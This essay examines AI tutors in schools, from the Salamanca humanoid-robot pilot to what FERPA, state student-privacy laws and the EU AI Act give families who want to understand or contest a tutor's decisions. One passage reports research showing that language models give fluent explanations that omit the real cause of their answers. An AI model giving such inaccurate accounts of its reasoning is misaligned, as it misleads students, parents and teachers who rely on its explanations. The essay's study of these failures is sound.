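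The superintendent, Mark Beehler, had sensible reasons for trying AI. He said in *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid* (Manno, 2026) that students get around bans and that schools should teach them to use the technology properly. The area's state senator hoped the program would bring tutoring to families who couldn't pay for it, in a district where 79% of students are economically disadvantaged. But the robot came to Beehler's attention through a former colleague who had met an investor at a dinner, not because he was looking for one.

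The plan ran into trouble at the first step because the district had not settled what work it was handing over to the robot. It told the state that the robot would have no role in delivering classroom instruction, but Betty Rosa, the state education commissioner, replied that a presentation to the board had called the robot a "tutoring platform". The district did better on content, because Salamanca City Central School District's announcement, *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center*, promised that the robot would use only approved curriculum and would answer "I don't know" to anything else.

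The public got conflicting accounts of how the system handled student data. The announcement said it did not collect personally identifiable information. Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, told Manno that students would give the robot an identification code so it could look up their learning data and continue the previous day's conversation. Any mention of self-harm would alert administrators, who could do little without finding out which student it was. Both accounts could be true if only the district could match codes to names, but a parent could not have worked that out from the announcement. Realbotix later said that student-linked information would stay encrypted and under the district's control.

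The announcement put teachers "at the center of every learning experience" but gave no rule for settling disagreements between a teacher and the robot. Kiguel suggested that teachers who lost their place in a lesson could ask the robot what came next. Beehler planned to judge the pilot mainly by feedback from students and teachers, although the students in Turkey had not noticed that a chatbot was harming their learning. The district planned to expand the program if the pilot succeeded. MeriTalk SLG, a news site on government technology, reported that Realbotix planned to reach about 500 students that same fall, which would have left little time to find out whether the pilot had worked.

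Students helped choose the robot's appearance, according to Gould's *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union* (2026), but that was the wrong decision to involve them in. The board had voted at a meeting with the contract attached to its agenda, which is roughly the procedure for a textbook, yet one parent learned of the plan from a Facebook post. Serious scrutiny came only after Manno's article in July. WKBW's *Salamanca City Central School District puts robotic AI-teaching assistant on hold* (2026) quotes a statement from the state teachers' union: "What stopped this robot was not a law." Zeide had advised schools in 2019 not to "wait for public outcry", and Salamanca shows that a vote on the public record is not enough to avoid one.

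People objected mainly to the robot's human form, its maker and its handling of data. They said much less about its teaching, such as when it would give a hint or how it would judge an answer. An ordinary-looking program with the same teaching choices might have started in September without objection. A bill introduced on September 2, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to humanoid robots* (2026), has a similar gap. It would make districts bar humanoid robots from teaching, tutoring and grading. Its full title also mentions AI avatars, but its definition covers only physical devices, so Salamanca's avatar could still tutor from a laptop.

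New York City took a broader approach the same day, announcing a moratorium on generative AI use that affects nearly 600,000 students. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that Los Angeles has adopted one too. A moratorium does cover the laptop, and it gives officials time to write contracts and rules for overriding an AI tutor. But while it lasts, they can't test those rules in their own classrooms.

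## What the law gives students and parents, and what regulators could add

When the moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles end, a parent whose daughter has spent three weeks on fractions will still need to find out why the AI tutor kept her there and how to get her moved on. In her chapter, Zeide calls a decision legible if the people it affects can understand how the system reached it, and contestable if they can challenge it and have it changed. In a passage that Kronk quotes, Zeide says both qualities are important for students, parents, teachers and administrators.

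By 2019, families had held the right to see and challenge school records for forty-five years. Zeide argues that this right means less if nobody can follow the decisions behind the records. Teachers, too, need some understanding of how a tool works before they can use professional judgment about it. If the tutor shows only that the girl is "not ready", her teacher can't tell whether she made mistakes, worked slowly or typed her answers in the wrong format.

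A family sometimes needs only one of the two. The girl could do ten fractions problems on paper in front of her teacher, who could move her on without knowing anything about the software. For a decision this small, the paper test is quicker than an explanation and probably more reliable. An explanation matters more when the tutor keeps making the same mistake, because someone then has to find the cause.

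### What FERPA covers when a tutor holds a student back

Congress passed the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, or FERPA, in 1974 after press reports about secret school files. Zeide (2017), in *The Limits of Education Purpose Limitations*, recounts that some schools had refused to show families their records for fear of creating self-fulfilling prophecies. Yet one educator's odd interpretation of a child's behavior could damage the child's later prospects.

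The law applies to education records, which the U.S. Department of Education's *34 CFR Part 99* defines as information in any form that relates directly to a student and that the school, or a party acting for it, maintains. The tutor's log of the girl's answers is therefore an education record even if it is stored on a company's server. The definition excludes a teacher's private notes kept only as a memory aid, so in this respect software gives parents more to inspect than a teacher does. But the mastery threshold and the map of skills apply to every student, so they probably aren't part of this girl's record.

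Her parents can't use FERPA to keep the log from the company. Schools normally need a parent's consent to disclose identifiable records, but they can disclose them without consent to a vendor they treat as a "school official" with a legitimate educational interest. The school must keep direct control of the data, which it can do through a contract, and the vendor generally can't pass the data on unless the school directs it to. Schools also have broad discretion to define "school official" and "legitimate educational interest" in their annual notices to families.

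Parents have a right to see the log. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the school to comply within a reasonable time, up to 45 days, so a girl held back for three weeks may have moved on to decimals before her parents see it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Does a school have to explain or interpret education records* confirms that the school must also respond to reasonable requests for explanations. Zeide (2022), in *Big Proctor*, an article on software that monitors students during online exams, argues that people have overlooked this duty. She proposes using FERPA's rights of review, explanation and contestation as a stop-gap until better laws are in place.

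The stop-gap would partly help with a tutor. If the log contains the number 0.58, the school should explain that this is the program's estimate of the chance that the girl has mastered the skill. It is much less clear that the school must explain why she needs 0.95 to move on, because its duty is to explain her record and the threshold isn't in it. The school also may not know why the threshold was set at 0.95.

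Parents who think the record is inaccurate or misleading can ask the school to amend it and can demand a hearing if it refuses. If they lose, they may add a statement of disagreement. According to a notice from USD 443, a Kansas school district, the school must keep the statement with the contested record and include it whenever it discloses the record.

This right covers errors of fact, not judgments. FERPA's sponsors explained in 1974 that parents could correct "an improperly recorded grade" but could not use the hearing to argue that the student deserved a higher one. A federal appeals court quoted them in *Mark Tarka v. William H. Cunningham*, a 1990 case in which the student conceded that his grade contained no mathematical error. A form letter from the U.S. Department of Education also excludes opinions and "other substantive decisions". Student Privacy Compass' *9 Steps to Privacy*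 gives placements as another example of an excluded decision, and holding a girl back in fractions resembles a small placement decision.

Suppose the girl answers two problems correctly, but the program misreads her first answer as wrong. With the settings in the earlier calculation, a correct log would give an estimate of 0.96, enough for her to move on, but the faulty log gives 0.58. FERPA lets her parents get the misread answer corrected, but it doesn't clearly oblige anyone to recalculate the estimate or let her move on. If the log is accurate and her parents think 0.95 is too strict for fractions, they can't use FERPA to change the threshold.

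An estimate like 0.58 is hard to classify under a law that separates facts from judgments, because it is neither a fact like her date of birth nor a teacher's judgment. A parent could argue that Congress meant to protect teachers' decisions and that a number no teacher has considered deserves less deference. The school could reply that it used its judgment when it chose the product. Zeide (2025), in *Student Privacy's Student Neglect*, reports that schools often have no formal procedure for contesting such inferences, so few parents will get to make this argument.

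The hearing may not be very independent. Zeide cites the legal scholar Fanna Gamal, who points out that the administrators who decide these cases often created the record themselves or work with the officials who did. If an AI tutor made the decision, they might be less defensive about it but also less able to explain it. Parents can also complain to the Department of Education, whose ultimate sanction is to withdraw federal funding from a school with a policy or practice of violations. Few schools could survive that, and the department seems unlikely to threaten it over a dispute about a fractions unit.

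### Laws that limit companies to school purposes

States have concentrated on what companies do with student data. In 2017, Zeide counted 91 student privacy laws passed by 38 states since 2013. The most common model was California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), which bars companies from selling student data, using it for targeted advertising, or profiling students for anything other than "K–12 purposes".

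SOPIPA defines educational purposes as those that schools, teachers or districts customarily direct, so a purpose counts as educational because a school asked for it, whatever its effect on students. Zeide describes this as procedural protection with little substance. Colorado instead limits companies to the purposes in their contracts, which gives parents a definite list to check, although the school still agrees to that list.

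SOPIPA also allows companies to use student data for adaptive or customized learning, as Zeide pointed out in her other 2017 article. The law had to allow some use of this kind, because an AI tutor can't adapt to a student without using her data. But a tutor complies with the law whether it keeps her on fractions for three weeks or lets her move on after a single lucky guess. The law does prohibit selling records of her mistakes to an advertiser, which was closer to what parents feared at the time.

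Even school and commercial purposes can be hard to tell apart. Zeide gives the example of a company that uses students' information both to teach them and to gauge demand for a new product. Her more serious objection is that these laws assume schools and students want the same thing. That assumption was usually safe with paper records, since a school could do little with a file except evaluate the student or keep its accreditation. Predictions gave schools new uses for the data, some of which work against the students.

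Her example is the plan at Mount St. Mary's University to press struggling freshmen to leave within their first month, which would have raised its retention rate. With invented numbers, if 80 of 400 freshmen would drop out during the year, the university would retain 80%. If it persuaded 20 of those 80 to leave before the official count, it would retain 320 of 380, or 84%, without helping anyone to stay. According to EDUCAUSE Review, the president maintained that the plan also served the students, who would stop wasting money on tuition. He may have been right about some of them, but the higher retention rate gave him a reason to believe this whether or not it was true.

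No company misused data in this plan, and improving retention sounds like an educational purpose. The case shows the weakness of the assumption behind SOPIPA, although the law itself didn't apply because it covers schools rather than universities. A school under pressure over test scores could do something similar with an AI tutor by giving extra teaching to pupils just below the pass mark and leaving those far below it to the software.

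### Students' interests and their parents'

Zeide's 2025 article extends this criticism to parents. FERPA rights belong to parents until the student turns 18 or starts college, so the girl working on fractions has no right of her own to see the log or challenge it. In the chapter, Zeide grouped students and parents as people who needed to understand the software, but she now argues that students may also need privacy from their parents.

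Tutors built on language models make the conflict sharper. Suppose a 15-year-old tells her tutor that she can't concentrate because her parents are fighting. If the school keeps the conversation, it is probably an education record, and her parents can read it under the same right that lets other parents find out about a misread fraction.

Zeide proposes giving students more rights as they get older. Parents would consent for children in elementary school, middle school students would have limited autonomy, and high school students would largely control their own information. FERPA's regulations already allow schools to give students additional rights, so a district could let a 12-year-old request a review of an AI tutor's decision without waiting for Congress, though it could not take away her parents' access.

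Another of her proposals, "technological due process", would let students contest unfair inferences as well as inaccurate facts, with simpler procedures for younger children. The 0.58 could then be challenged. She would also have lawmakers regulate vendors directly and hold those who handle student data to duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. These duties would apply whether or not families read privacy policies. In the University of Nebraska's *Zeide’s research highlights need for digital privacy laws* (2025), Zeide says that everyone, including her, clicks "I agree". She presents her principles as preliminary, and they don't specify who would hear the girl's appeal or how quickly, though an appeal over a three-week delay would need a fast decision to be useful.

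### Whether teachers explain themselves any better

Kronk sums up the chapter's contrast between teachers and software by observing that you can ask a human why. But people's answers are not very reliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A teacher who says a girl "isn't ready" may be just as mistaken about why he thinks so.

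In the Tech Refactored podcast interview *Automated Human Evaluation and Student Privacy* (2022), Zeide said that "humans are biased, bots are biased", and that people should ask which errors they can accept and how well each process prevents, detects and fixes them. Her argument doesn't depend on teachers being transparent, and it is better than the contrast Kronk draws. A parent can talk to a teacher and see a change the next day, even if the teacher never gives the true reason. An error in the software may be easier to detect, because the log keeps every answer, but the school often has to wait for the company to fix it.

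A language model complicates the comparison because, if asked why the girl is still on fractions, it will produce a fluent, sympathetic reason. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment much like the stockings one on language models. They gave the models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found similar omissions in newer models that write out their reasoning before answering.

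A model's stated reason should therefore count as an explanation only after someone has checked it. If the tutor's stated reason is that the girl added the denominators in two problems, her teacher can check whether she did. Even if she did, that may not be why the tutor kept her on fractions. The school could find out by running the session again with those two answers corrected. If the tutor still keeps her on fractions, something else caused the decision. Nobody can rerun a teacher's decision this way, so the software's decisions could in principle be easier to check than a person's, as long as the company keeps the old version and lets the school use it.

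A school can explain the older kind of program's decisions without such an investigation. It could tell the girl that her estimate is 0.58, that she needs 0.95 and that two more correct answers will get her there. That fully explains the decision, though it doesn't justify the threshold. Zeide warned in EDUCAUSE Review that attempts to explain more complex systems produce "very crude" accounts.

### The rules in late 2026

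The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving families the explanations Zeide wants. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when those outcomes are used to steer a student's learning. A tutor that measures the girl's grasp of fractions and chooses her next lesson appears to fit this description. A chatbot that only answers her questions may not, although such a chatbot lowered students' exam scores in the Turkish experiment.

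Under the EU AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems must document them and design them for human oversight, and schools must assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties address Zeide's concern about teachers' professional judgment better than anything in FERPA does. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A student who loses a place in an academic track might qualify, but one who is kept on fractions for three weeks probably wouldn't.

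The AI Act's right to an explanation does not entitle a family to a different decision. To seek one, a European family would have to use the EU's older data protection law, which lets people contest some fully automated decisions. The AI Act also does little about the shift of authority to vendors. Companies that sell educational systems generally assess their own compliance, and no regulator reviews choices such as whether a hint should come after one mistake or three. Schools also do not yet have to comply with the Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties, and that those for uses on the Annex III list now start on December 2, 2027.

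The United States has no equivalent. Clarke (2026) writes that adaptive platforms such as DreamBox and Lexia Core5 shape daily instruction across the country without "meaningful federal oversight". In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools they could spend federal grants on AI, including for tutoring. The letter's principles for responsible use include transparency and leadership by educators, which Zeide also asked for. But the principles give parents no new rights, so the girl's family would still have to rely on FERPA.

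Some states have acted on the fear that AI will replace teachers. California's Assembly Bill 2370 (2024) requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person, and Illinois' House Bill 1859 (2025) bars community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction. These laws require a human instructor, but that instructor can still accept every decision the software makes. Neither law applies to a fifth-grade classroom. Ohio came closer to the deliberate choices Zeide wants when it required school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, though a district can comply by copying the state's model policy.

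### A pause and an independent reviewer

The National Education Policy Center, a research center at the University of Colorado Boulder, wants far more than this. Boninger, Molnar and Saldaña (2019) shared Zeide's worry that companies were taking over educational decisions. In *Personalized Learning and the Digital Privatization of Curriculum and Teaching*, published a few months before her preprint, they called for a pause in adopting personalized learning until each state had an independent body to oversee it. Outside experts would approve the curriculum, the teaching approach, the tests and the assumptions behind every algorithm before a school used them.

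In *Time for a Pause*, Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) renewed the call and applied it to AI in general. They would also forbid schools to use technology whose workings regulators can't inspect, unless the school shows that the technology is the only way to achieve a valid purpose and that it improves on existing practice. Taken literally, this rule would exclude almost every tutor built on a language model, because a human tutor could nearly always serve the same purpose.

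Williamson and colleagues' best argument for a pause is that AI is hard to remove. Once a school's lessons, records and reports all run through a system, they warn, removing it means dismantling everything around it. The case for an outside reviewer is even stronger. A district with three administrators can't audit a language model, and it makes no sense for hundreds of districts to try separately when one competent team could test a tutor for the whole state.

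Zeide would let communities hand over teaching if they have thought about it properly. The case for her position is that many of the choices in an AI tutor depend on values rather than expertise. A reviewer can establish that one tutor produces better results on the next quiz and another produces better results a month later, but a community may reasonably care more about either. A state body that approved only one of them would take the decision from the company without returning it to parents and teachers. A general pause would also hold back students who would have learned more with a good tutor. Williamson and colleagues were justified in writing in 2024 that compelling evidence for AI tutors was scarce, but the Harvard and Eedi trials have since made that harm harder to ignore.

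The two positions are compatible if the state does the testing and the district makes the choice. The state's reviewers would publish how each tutor behaves and what students can do without it afterwards, and would repeat the tests after major updates. They could reserve bans for products that do clear harm.

Zeide supported a pause of that narrower kind in *Big Proctor*, which called for a moratorium on online exam monitoring until companies could show that their products were accurate and fair. In the podcast she described software that flagged students as suspicious for looking down too long or talking to themselves, but missed much of the real cheating. By the standard in *Big Proctor*, a state would have had good grounds to keep GPT Base out of mathematics classes, but much weaker grounds to ban GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model.
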